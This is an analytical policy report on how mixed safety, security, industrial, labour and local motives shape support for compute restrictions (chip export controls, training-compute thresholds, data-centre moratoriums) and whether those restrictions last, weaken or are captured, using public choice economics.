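# How mixed safety and economic motives shape the durability of compute restrictions

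## Compute restrictions and the groups that support them

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousands in large data centres. A compute restriction is any rule that limits who may buy, make, house or use large amounts of compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. At least 100 American localities had also approved pauses on new data centres by July 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). More restrictions may follow. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for bills that would further restrict chip sales to China, and committee members want those bills included in the year-end defence law, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott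 Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

People support compute restrictions for different reasons. Some fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Others want to keep a military lead over China, protect an industry or a job, or stop their electricity bills from rising. Groups that support the same restriction for different reasons form a mixed coalition. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for coalitions in which one group makes the moral case and another profits. Such coalitions can pass laws that no member could pass alone. This report examines whether the resulting restrictions last or weaken, and whether they end up serving a purpose that some of their first supporters never shared.

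### Why governments can restrict compute

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can pass on, while chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on this difference. Governments can detect compute because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. They can block access to it by stopping deliveries, and they can measure it in chips or in the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Very few companies make the hardware.

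Export controls depend heavily on there being so few of those companies. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, the Dutch firm ASML is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In 2025, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of both high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip, and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the chip. They took only about 12% of advanced chip production, so memory and packaging were the tighter bottleneck that year.

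Ownership of AI compute is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's quarterly tally, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

Limits on compute work far better against training a model than against running one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. To contain a dangerous model that already exists, a government must therefore watch small clusters as well as huge ones. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with AI catastrophe.

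Some analysts doubt that chips will remain a point of control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to widespread smuggling and to better algorithms, which let developers do more with less hardware; the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. This is a good argument against expecting the controls to stop Chinese AI, but a weaker one against the view in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* that they can slow it. Chatham House acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that smugglers could supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap.

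### The main kinds of restriction

Chip export licensing requires a company to get its government's permission before shipping chips above a set performance level to certain countries. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Equipment controls apply one step earlier, by keeping a rival from buying the machines it could use to make its own chips. These controls require allies' cooperation because, according to the American Action Forum, the United States accounts for 41% of the value that equipment makers add, and Europe and Japan for 24% each.

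Both kinds of control have gaps. Chips get smuggled, and the proposed remedy is to track them. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills now before Congress, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported chips are still where they should be, such as location signals or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the bill, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and that advance notice would give a smuggler time to hide the evidence. Chinese firms can also rent computing power in a third country without any chip entering China. Limits on remote access would bring such rentals under export law.

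A training-compute threshold applies to the training run, regardless of who owns the chips. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports above its own threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both schemes relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Neither prohibited any training run. Barnett describes a much stronger version, in which states would prohibit every training run above the threshold.

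A data-centre moratorium stops construction or permitting, usually for a fixed period. It is imprecise because it applies regardless of what the owner plans to compute, but a town or county can pass one without federal action.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government also applied export law to AI models themselves, requiring the developer Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Controls on models are distinct from compute restrictions, though many of the same people support both.

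### What each group wants

Safety supporters back compute restrictions to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Barnett lists what they might ask for: a ban on training above a threshold, monitored data centres for all large clusters of chips, and a record of each new chip from the factory onwards. The plan also calls for limits on research that would let people build dangerous models with less compute, and for verification that rival states could trust. Barnett wants governments to keep this option open, even if they do not yet think it justified. Success would mean that no country trains a catastrophically dangerous model. An American lead would not be enough, because such a model would be just as dangerous if an American developer trained it.

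Security supporters care about the gap between the United States and China, so they count restrictions as a success if Chinese AI slows down while American AI carries on. The analyst Craig Singleton said "Compute is power" and called advanced chips "strategic assets" in *Secure Line Readout* (2026), a bulletin from the hawkish Washington lobby group FDD Action. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House committee on China, was more specific in Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025), saying that the Chinese Communist Party wanted the best chips for its armed forces, for surveillance and for the persecution of the Uyghurs. The military motive also appears in the name of a pending bill in Congress, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, where "WATCH" stands for "Weaponizable Advanced Technology to Covered High-Risk Actors".

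Security supporters disagree about strategy. An April 2025 essay in UnHerd divides them into those who would "Accelerate America" and those who would "Obstruct China", and suggests that officials lean towards obstruction the more they fear the technology itself. The essay places a policy of American self-restraint in return for verifiable international agreements at the far end of the obstructing camp. Someone who holds that view wants nearly what Barnett wants, and more than one label can fit the same person because the labels describe motives.

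Economic beneficiaries are firms, unions, regions or treasuries that gain money, jobs or market share from a restriction. They measure its success by their orders, market share or revenue. Nvidia, the largest chip firm, opposes export restrictions. In January 2025 it complained that new rules would weaken American competitiveness, according to Semafor. But a security rule can also benefit domestic interests. The 2026 licence rule for chips bound for China requires that exports not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers and that an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States test samples first, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The government paired that rule with a 25% tariff on certain chips, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* examines. Chip buyers, testing laboratories and the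 Treasury can all gain from this arrangement, but the laboratories and the Treasury gain only if the sales go ahead.

Concerns about jobs lead some workers to support compute restrictions and others to oppose them. Writers, actors and drivers fear that AI will replace them, while members of construction unions build the data centres. When a town cancels a project, some union members therefore see a small victory over automation, while others see lost wages. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) found blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly on opposite sides. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that by September AI companies and unions had formed a joint group to work with governments on data-centre standards.

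Many opponents of data centres are concerned about local effects. More than a hundred people spoke against a proposed site at a meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025, and almost two thirds of the speakers mentioned water, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The same article judges the worry about water exaggerated and the worry about electricity better founded. Environmental groups have also campaigned nationally. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced a letter to Congress from more than 520 organisations. For residents, success can simply mean that the developer leaves. One developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar project a hundred miles to the north, so the residents got what they wanted but the world's total compute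 may be no smaller.

| Motive | Chips for rival states | Compute at home | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Limit | Limit | No state trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Military advantage | Deny | Expand, in most cases | The rival stays behind |
| Domestic industry | Sell, or deny where that helps home buyers | Expand | Orders, market share, revenue |
| Jobs | Little direct stake | Builders expand; workers who fear automation limit | Construction work, or fewer jobs lost |
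| Local costs | No direct stake | Limit nearby | Bills, water and noise do not get worse |

Safety and security supporters can agree to deny chips to China, but most of them disagree about restricting compute in the United States. China's share of the world's AI compute, about 5%, is close to what security supporters hope for. Safety supporters are also concerned about the five American companies that own 71% of it, because no chip export control limits what those companies can train. On data centres, safety supporters' natural allies are residents and workers who fear automation, few of whom have any stake in chip exports. Safety supporters are the only group in the grid that wants limits in both countries, so they have to find different partners for each.

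A less obvious problem is that export controls give China a reason to build its own chip factories. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, after a pause in Nvidia's official sales there. Barnett's plan needs a short supply chain, because inspectors can watch a few factories but not hundreds. People who support the controls for security reasons may think several years' delay is worth having more Chinese factories, but those who support them for safety reasons may have lost the short supply chain that would have made a worldwide limit enforceable.

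Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to put nearly all these motives into one law. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would halt work on AI data centres until Congress had provided for federal safety review of AI products, a share of the gains for workers, and data centres that create union jobs without raising electricity bills or harming the environment. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) appeals to both "the safety of humanity" and utility prices.

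Understanding AI argues that such a bill could rally groups that otherwise have little in common, but Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* argues that a single unwieldy remedy for so many problems makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. Brookings reports that the bill has gained little support so far, especially among members of both parties who worry about ceding AI development to China. Even if it passed, a later Congress could resolve the issue of electricity costs, lift the ban and leave the other problems unsolved. Supporters who had joined because of electricity costs would have little reason to object.

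### Durability, dilution and capture

Durability is how long a rule survives. A rule that is still in force after twenty years is durable, whatever it does by then.

Dilution is the loss of a rule's strictness through exemptions, generous licences, weak enforcement or a failure to update it. It can happen even if the rule's text stays the same. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a developer who stayed under a fixed cap could, after two years, reach a level of ability that once required nine times as much compute.

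Capture occurs when a firm or other private interest bends a rule away from its public purpose to serve itself, so a firm that merely profits from a rule has not captured it.

Suppose a country limits the building of new data centres. Compute becomes scarce, and the companies that already own large sites can charge more for it. They collect rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, earned because a rule limits competition or supply. Collecting rent doesn't mean they have captured the rule, but they do capture it if they then persuade the legislature to exempt upgrades at existing sites. They can now add chips almost as fast as before while newcomers cannot build, and they will defend the limit against repeal for as long as it is profitable. The limit is then durable but does very little for safety, so its survival alone is not evidence that it works.

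It therefore helps to ask first whether a restriction still serves its purpose, then who gains from it, and then whether the partners supporting it will stay together. The history of alcohol laws bears on the third question. Pollution law shows who gets to write the details, and shipping, ethanol and clean-energy credits show what beneficiaries defend once they have it. Earlier controls on computers and satellites help with the choice between an agency rule and a statute. An analyst can then ask the same questions about the chip controls, the bills before Congress and the data-centre moratoriums. The remaining practical question is which allies a safety supporter should choose and what safeguards to ask of them.

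## How to tell whether a restriction is still doing its job

Supporters of a compute restriction can nearly always find some sign that it is working. They can point out that the rule is still in force, that officials still refuse some licences, or that the White House still calls it a security measure. A useful test is one the restriction could fail, and supporters need to define failure before they know the result.

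### Is it still in force?

A restriction has not survived if it no longer obliges anyone to do anything, which is easy to check. How much survival proves is harder to judge because it depends on how often laws end in general.

Congress seldom repeals a major law. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. This count can't be converted to a rate because it leaves out how many major laws Congress could have repealed. But Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* describes a comparison of bills introduced over 60 years, in which repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. This is partly because repeals leave less room for bargaining. The sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority,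 while a repeal offers a take-it-or-leave-it choice between the law and whatever came before it. An existing law has also created groups who would lose money if it were repealed.

Federal programmes look much less secure. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 that the government set up between 1971 and 2003. They found that cuts, alterations and eliminations were common, and more so after control of Congress changed hands, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. This is consistent with repeals being rare, because Congress can shrink or close a programme without changing the statute it depends on. Chip controls are closer to programmes than to landmark laws in this respect, because most are agency rules that BIS can change without a vote. The Commerce Department announced the end of its January 2025 "diffusion"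 rule on worldwide chip exports within four months of issuing it.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that diverse political coalitions make less durable laws than strong, unified ones do. They define diversity as divided government and ideological distance between the House and the Senate, which is different from having mixed motives. Safety campaigners, China hawks and chip buyers can all work through one party, and a law with a single motive can pass with both parties' votes. Maltzman and Shipan also count a law as changed whenever Congress amends it, even if the amendment makes it stronger. Their finding is a reason to expect changes to a chip law passed under divided government, but it doesn't show whether those changes will strengthen or weaken the law.

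A rule may also be weak from its first day if it looks temporary. In a report on a later project, which Grantome reproduces, the same researchers point out that people who expect a law to change will not invest in complying with it. For example, a cloud company that expects Congress to drop location checks on chips has little reason to pay for them.

Repeals come in bursts. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015), a research summary, reports that they are most likely when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long spell in the minority. For the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal. Tax laws and wartime laws were especially likely to be repealed, and wartime laws were often repealed soon after the war ended.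 A restriction based on rivalry with China could face a similar risk if relations improved, though this is a guess by analogy. Ragusa says the risk is greatest in a law's first ten years, so a chip law passed in December 2026 would be at greatest risk until about 2036.

A law's survival past the danger period is only weak evidence that people still support it. *How long do policy changes matter* compares measures that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in American state referendums since 1900. This is a good natural experiment because both groups began with almost the same public support. Many policies then stayed in place, or stayed off the books, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently wanted, apparently because people had stopped paying attention. Sustained campaigns for repeal are rare. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) identify only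 three major drives against domestic measures since 1900, and only the one against Prohibition succeeded.

### Is it still as strict?

Republicans campaigned for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and failed in 2017, but they did cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0. Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of the law's most consequential provisions, some of which never took effect. The Act is still in force, but in several respects it is much more modest than the law President Obama signed.

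Policies can also change without anyone repealing any part of them. Jacob Hacker, in a 2004 article on the American welfare state, and Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), name the main ways this happens. One is drift, in which the world changes and lawmakers do not update the policy. A minimum wage set in dollars loses value with inflation, and a limit on training compute constrains developers less as they learn to do more with less compute.

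Layering means adding provisions to an old policy until they change what the policy does. The 25% tariff that the government paired with its 2026 licence rule for chips bound for China could work this way, because the licence rule remains but the Treasury now has a financial interest in approvals. Conversion means using an existing policy for a new purpose. If officials began granting chip licences in return for trade concessions, they would convert a security rule into a bargaining tool without changing its text.

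Hacker's account also helps predict which change will occur. Drift is likely where opponents can block new legislation and officials have little discretion over how to apply existing laws. If officials have wide discretion instead, conversion is the greater danger. Layering suits opponents who can pass new laws but cannot defeat the old policy's defenders. Supporters of a chip limit should therefore watch for drift if Congress writes the number into a statute and then deadlocks, and for changes in what BIS uses the limit for if Congress lets BIS set it.

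Supporters can test whether a restriction is still as strict as it was by checking whether buyers or developers can now do something they could not do when it took effect. For a chip control, they might measure the total computing power that Chinese firms can obtain, whether they buy it, smuggle it or rent it abroad. For a limit on training, they would measure how capable a model developers can train without breaking the limit. Counting licence refusals is a poor substitute, because firms stop applying for licences they expect officials to refuse.

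A fixed threshold can become stricter as well as looser over time. As chips improve, it starts to cover ordinary products, and exporters ask for a higher one. American officials repeatedly raised their limits on computers in the 1990s for this reason. But better algorithms make each chip more useful, so holding AI capability constant requires lowering the threshold. Industry and safety supporters can both be right that a threshold is out of date, but they will want to move it in opposite directions.

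### Whose purpose does it serve?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss say they think scholars allege capture too readily. They define capture as a regulated industry repeatedly turning regulation to its own benefit through its own intent and action. To prove it, an accuser must first set out and defend an account of the public interest that others could challenge. The accuser must then show that the industry meant to shift the policy and acted to do so, and that the policy shifted as a result.

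They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule that is still worth having. A safety supporter might reasonably defend a weakly captured chip control and try to repair it, but should want a strongly captured one removed.

In December 2025, the US government decided to let selected Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip, in return for a share of the revenue. Nvidia had publicly opposed export restrictions, which is evidence that it wanted looser rules and acted to get them. The decision doesn't show that Nvidia caused the change, because a president who liked the revenue or wanted a deal with China might have done the same anyway. There is also no agreed public interest to measure the change against. People who support the restrictions on security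 grounds would say the public interest was in denying China the chips, while defenders of the sale could say it was in keeping Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers.

This problem will come up in almost any mixed coalition, because its members never had to agree on what the restriction was for. A better test is to write down each partner's purpose and check the rule against each one separately. That also catches changes that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would miss. For example, if a government now keeps a chip rule mainly for the revenue, the rule's purpose has changed even if no industry has captured it.

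### Would a clear definition have held?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American chip policy has been unstable because nobody in government had defined the "weaponization" of AI in a form that anyone could test. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI cited chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, but its reporting requirement applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The chip controls were based on processing power and the speed of connections between chips.

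On their account, this made the thresholds easy to renegotiate. The Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, citing its burden on industry and its effect on diplomacy, and did not have to show that the danger had passed. By the time of the later H200 decision, the debate had become a negotiation over private interests and competitiveness, and the word "security" was applied to whatever threshold was convenient.

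Gupta and Reddie propose to define weaponization by effects. An AI system would count as weaponized if someone deliberately used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it was immediately capable of doing so. Substantially helping with any of these would also count. Government bodies independent of the AI companies would test systems on tasks such as designing a toxic molecule or writing a working cyberattack. Officials would use the results to set thresholds for chips and models, and would revise them as the results changed.

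They are surely right that vagueness made the reversal easier. An official who wants to relax a limit despite a failed safety test has more to explain than one who can talk only about competitiveness. It is much less clear that a definition would have stopped a determined government, because the people who can withdraw a threshold can usually also rewrite a definition or interpret it loosely. For example, one side could argue that H200s would give China an "asymmetric advantage", and the other that they wouldn't because China would still be behind.

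Research on repeals also suggests that evidence of whether a restriction works has limited influence on whether it lasts. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective; party unity and a new majority explain far more. If lawmakers pay so little attention to whether a law works, measuring its effects better will protect it only a little. Agencies may be different, since they often have to give reasons for what they do. Congress set the health insurance mandate's penalty to zero even though everyone knew what the penalty was. The diffusion rule is also a single case in which the presidency changed hands, and that alone could explain most of what happened.

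Defining the harm might even have reduced support for the restrictions, because groups with different fears can agree on a chip's maximum speed without agreeing on what they are afraid of. Gupta and Reddie's definition would exclude a large model with benign uses if there were no credible scenario for misuse, and they think governments should encourage developers to push the frontier. Supporters concerned with security can accept that, but someone who fears losing control of a very capable general model can't. Scheffler traces part of the health law's erosion to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", the tension between getting a law passed and making it last, and leaving the harm undefined looks like a tradeoff of that kind.

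### What a fixed threshold lets through

Drift in a compute threshold is unusual because we can quantify it. Suppose Congress prohibited training runs above 10^26 operations and then left the limit alone. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit achieves what once took *k*^*t* times as much compute. To hold the permitted capability constant, Congress would have to divide the limit by *k*^*t*. Barnett cites estimates of *k* between 3 and 60.

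| Years since the limit was set | Extra capability admitted if *k* = 3 | Limit needed if *k* = 3 | Extra capability admitted if *k* = 60 | Limit needed if *k* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10^26 | None | 10^26 |
| 1 | Equal to 3 times the compute | 3.3 × 10^25 | Equal to 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | Equal to 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | Equal to 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | Equal to 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | Equal to 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

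At the slow rate, the limit would have to halve every seven or eight months. It would reach 10^25, the level at which the European Union's extra duties for developers begin, in a little over two years. Congress could more or less keep up by revising the number in every annual defence law. At the fast rate, the limit would have to halve every two months, which is too fast for any legislature and most agencies. After two years it would be 360 times lower than the European threshold.

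The range is so wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The top figure is for "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Developers who are catching up can learn from stronger models. Under a worldwide limit, nobody could legally train those stronger models, so the true rate would probably be well below 60. A limit in one country wouldn't lower the rate in this way, because developers elsewhere would keep training them.

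Even at the slow rate, a fixed limit soon stops restricting much, and the table leaves out some of the erosion. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, which uses compute that a limit on training doesn't cover. They can also split one large training run across many small clusters that inspectors don't monitor.

The research limits in Barnett's plan are meant to lower *k* itself, and Barnett argues that a pause of more than a few months would probably need some. Safety supporters would then be asking for much more, because a government would have to restrict what scientists study and publish as well as what companies build.

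A government also could not simply wait and tighten the rule later. Barnett sorts the ways of losing control over AI by how easily governments could undo them. Governments could reverse the growth of AI companies' political influence, or another state's refusal to accept inspections. Recovering chips that had spread beyond anyone's records would be difficult, and making developers forget an efficient training method would be almost impossible. If one consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, no compute threshold would help. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and therefore recommends acting early. The argument is sound if the danger is as great as Barnett fears, but it will not persuade a partner who joined for other reasons.

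Most of the other partners would refuse a falling limit at home, since chip firms, construction unions and most security supporters want American compute to grow. Large AI companies might tolerate a falling limit that triggered only paperwork, but they would fight one that prohibited training. Gupta and Reddie note that large companies can absorb compliance costs that smaller laboratories often cannot. Residents worried about their electricity bills would have little reason to care.

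Security supporters might well back tighter limits on chips for China, but they need them less than safety supporters do, because better algorithms also help American developers. If both countries' algorithms improve at the same rate, Chinese models under a fixed chip limit become more capable every year but stay about as far behind American models.

Gupta and Reddie would call this false comfort, because some military uses need very little compute. Ukraine's armed forces deploy models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. This is a serious objection to using the gap between leading models to measure military safety. Still, many supporters of the chip controls care about that gap, and a limit left unchanged for two years can pass their test while badly failing the safety supporters' test. A clause requiring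 regular reviews of the limit would then help only if someone besides the safety supporters wanted the limit lowered.

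## How to work out who gains from a restriction

A safety supporter who wants Congress to keep lowering a limit on training compute needs to know who else would lobby for it. To find out, they can use public choice, the branch of economics that studies politics as a kind of market. Public choice economists assume that firms, officials and voters pursue their own interests in politics much as they do elsewhere, then ask who gains from a rule, who loses, and which of them will bother to act.

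The tools are easiest to learn on a simple case, such as the limit on building new data centres that lets existing owners collect rent. Suppose four companies own all the large sites and the limit earns them an extra $2 billion a year, split equally. Their customers pass on the higher prices, so 100 million households ultimately pay.

### Who has enough at stake to organise?

Each company gains $500 million a year and each household loses $20. A company could spend $50 million a year on lobbying and still be $450 million better off. A household that spent an afternoon reading about building permits would probably use up time worth more than the $20 the limit costs it.

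In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson explained that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each of them benefits from the group's success whether or not they helped. He made exceptions, quoted in Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, for very small groups and for groups that use coercion "or some other special device" to make members contribute. A self-interested member will pay for lobbying only if its own share of the resulting gain exceeds what it pays. Each of the four companies gets a quarter of any gain, so a dollar of lobbying is worthwhile for one of them if it earns the group more than $4. For a household acting alone, that dollar would have to save all households together more than $100 million. Small groups also cost less to organise, according to lecture slides from UC San Diego.

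An analyst should therefore list what each member stands to gain or lose, as well as the totals. If a handful of software firms rent most of the country's compute, for example, the losses are concentrated too. Those firms then have as much reason to lobby as the four owners, and the limit will be much harder to pass.

Safety supporters are at a disadvantage under this argument, because nearly everyone would benefit from avoiding an AI catastrophe, including people who gave nothing to the campaign. Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, the thesis is false, since people do give time and money to causes that mostly benefit strangers. But it is still a good reason to expect safety groups to have less money than their cause justifies, and to look for partners who have more.

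### What form does the gain take?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from government: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that weaken substitutes or encourage complementary products, and price-fixing. Cash is often less attractive than it looks, because the industry has to share a subsidy with every newcomer. A $2 billion subsidy for data centres, for example, would attract builders until each company's share was small, whereas a limit on building raises existing owners' income and keeps new builders out.

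Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Distinguishing capture from acquisition is useful because a rule that an industry acquired, in Stigler's sense, served the industry from the start.

Stigler's example of oil import quotas is especially relevant to chips because the official argument for the quotas was that national defence would require domestic oil in a war. The quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. Stigler observes that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply, since the Treasury would have kept the profits. Instead, refiners received the quotas free. The smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest got 3.8%, which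 Stigler attributes to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

This suggests a practical test, which is to find another rule that would serve the stated purpose equally well without the rent and see who objects to it. In the data-centre case, the government could keep the limit and charge existing sites a yearly fee that took back the extra $2 billion. Any company would complain about the fee, but if the four owners stopped supporting the limit altogether, they had probably supported it for the rent.

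Small details of a restriction can show who gains from it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more. A truck does the same damage to a road either way, but one running between two stations competes with the railway.

Stigler also tested the idea across the states. Trucks threatened railways most on short journeys, so railways should have pressed hardest for low weight limits where the average rail haul was short. Farmers who owned trucks would have wanted higher limits, and states with better roads should have had higher limits because their roads could bear heavier loads. All three predictions held. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

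### How much can the winners take?

Even a well-organised industry rarely gets everything it wants. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman described an official who needs support from both an industry and its customers. Raising the industry's price wins support from the industry but loses it from customers. The official keeps raising the price until one more dollar would lose as much support as it gained. That point is normally between the competitive price and the price a monopolist would choose.

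In the data-centre case, the government might exempt hospitals or permit a few new sites each year. These exemptions would weaken the restriction, as safety supporters would point out, but they may also keep angry customers from campaigning for repeal.

A rule usually takes more from the losers than it gives the winners, because people also abandon useful projects that the rule has made too expensive. Economists call the difference a deadweight cost. Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) adds that a higher deadweight cost discourages lobbying by those who receive a subsidy and encourages it by those who pay. Suppose one version of the building limit costs customers $2.2 billion and another costs them $5 billion, while both give the owners $2 billion. The second version gives customers much more reason to fight the limit without giving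 the owners any more reason to defend it.

In Becker's model, the people protected by a rule that prevents real harm have a reason to support it, and this offsets some of the pressure from those who pay for it. But wasteful rules can also last. The oil quotas lasted from 1959 to 1973, although by Stigler's figures they cost consumers at least twice what they were worth to the industry.

### Why the moral partner matters

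This doesn't explain how four companies persuade a legislature to make everybody else poorer. Bruce Yandle's answer was that they need a respectable ally. Yandle begins *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by admitting to having wrongly thought that regulators chose expensive rules by mistake and would choose better ones if they learned a little economics. In 1976, Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed regulations, and found that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics. Some people in the regulated industries also feared that the reviewers would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

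Yandle instead assumed that regulators minimise their own burdens: making mistakes, enforcing complicated rules, and annoying legislators whose districts might suffer. A simple rule that applies to everyone keeps these burdens low, even if it is a wasteful way to reduce pollution or drunkenness. Industry and labour, meanwhile, want protection from competition, new technology and losses. Their best opportunity is a public worry whose "solution" happens to move money to them.

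Laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays are the model case of a restriction backed by mixed motives. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, bootleggers gained customers, and regulators got laws that were easy to administer. Such a coalition is hard to break up because both partners fought for the law and neither wants it reconsidered. Yandle thought it would usually take an outside shock to break one up, and he listed four shocks that can change what people want from a rule.

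New technology can make a protected business obsolete, or create better businesses that the rules keep the protected firm from entering. AT&T had a legal monopoly on a network of telephone wires, but microwave and satellite links came to offer better prospects, and the rules kept AT&T out of some of them. Population shifts can make a protected pattern of production too expensive to keep up. Changes in the cost of labour, materials or capital matter because firms ask for rules that suit the prices they expect. American trucking rules, for example, forced lorries to take roundabout routes and return empty, which became much more costly when fuel prices jumped. Voters can also learn from new information that a rule costs them more than it gives them.

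The same list applies to the building limit. The four owners might turn against it if new chips needed a kind of building they didn't have, if their customers moved to a region where they had no sites, or if electricity at their old sites became very expensive. Households might turn against it once a newspaper worked out the $20 it costs them.

Yandle also considered the officials who supply regulation. In research he cites, the Federal Trade Commission's behaviour changed with the political makeup of its oversight committees in Congress, and the commission was less likely to act against firms based in committee members' districts. An analyst should therefore find out which committee oversees a rule and which firms have factories or data centres in its members' districts.

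Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) put more weight on durability, arguing that social regulation lasts when both moral campaigners and beneficiaries demand it. Moral campaigners give politicians a public reason to act and later watch whether officials enforce the rule, so the beneficiaries don't have to. Beneficiaries help pay the political costs and care most about the rule's details, since a bootlegger, for example, wants to stop legal Sunday sales but not Sunday drinking.

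In one of Yandle's cases, American courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared, and its profit for the first quarter of 1992 rose 81% to $86.6 million. A limit on building data centres would affect existing owners in much the same way. The profit increase doesn't show that Weyerhaeuser brought about the restrictions.

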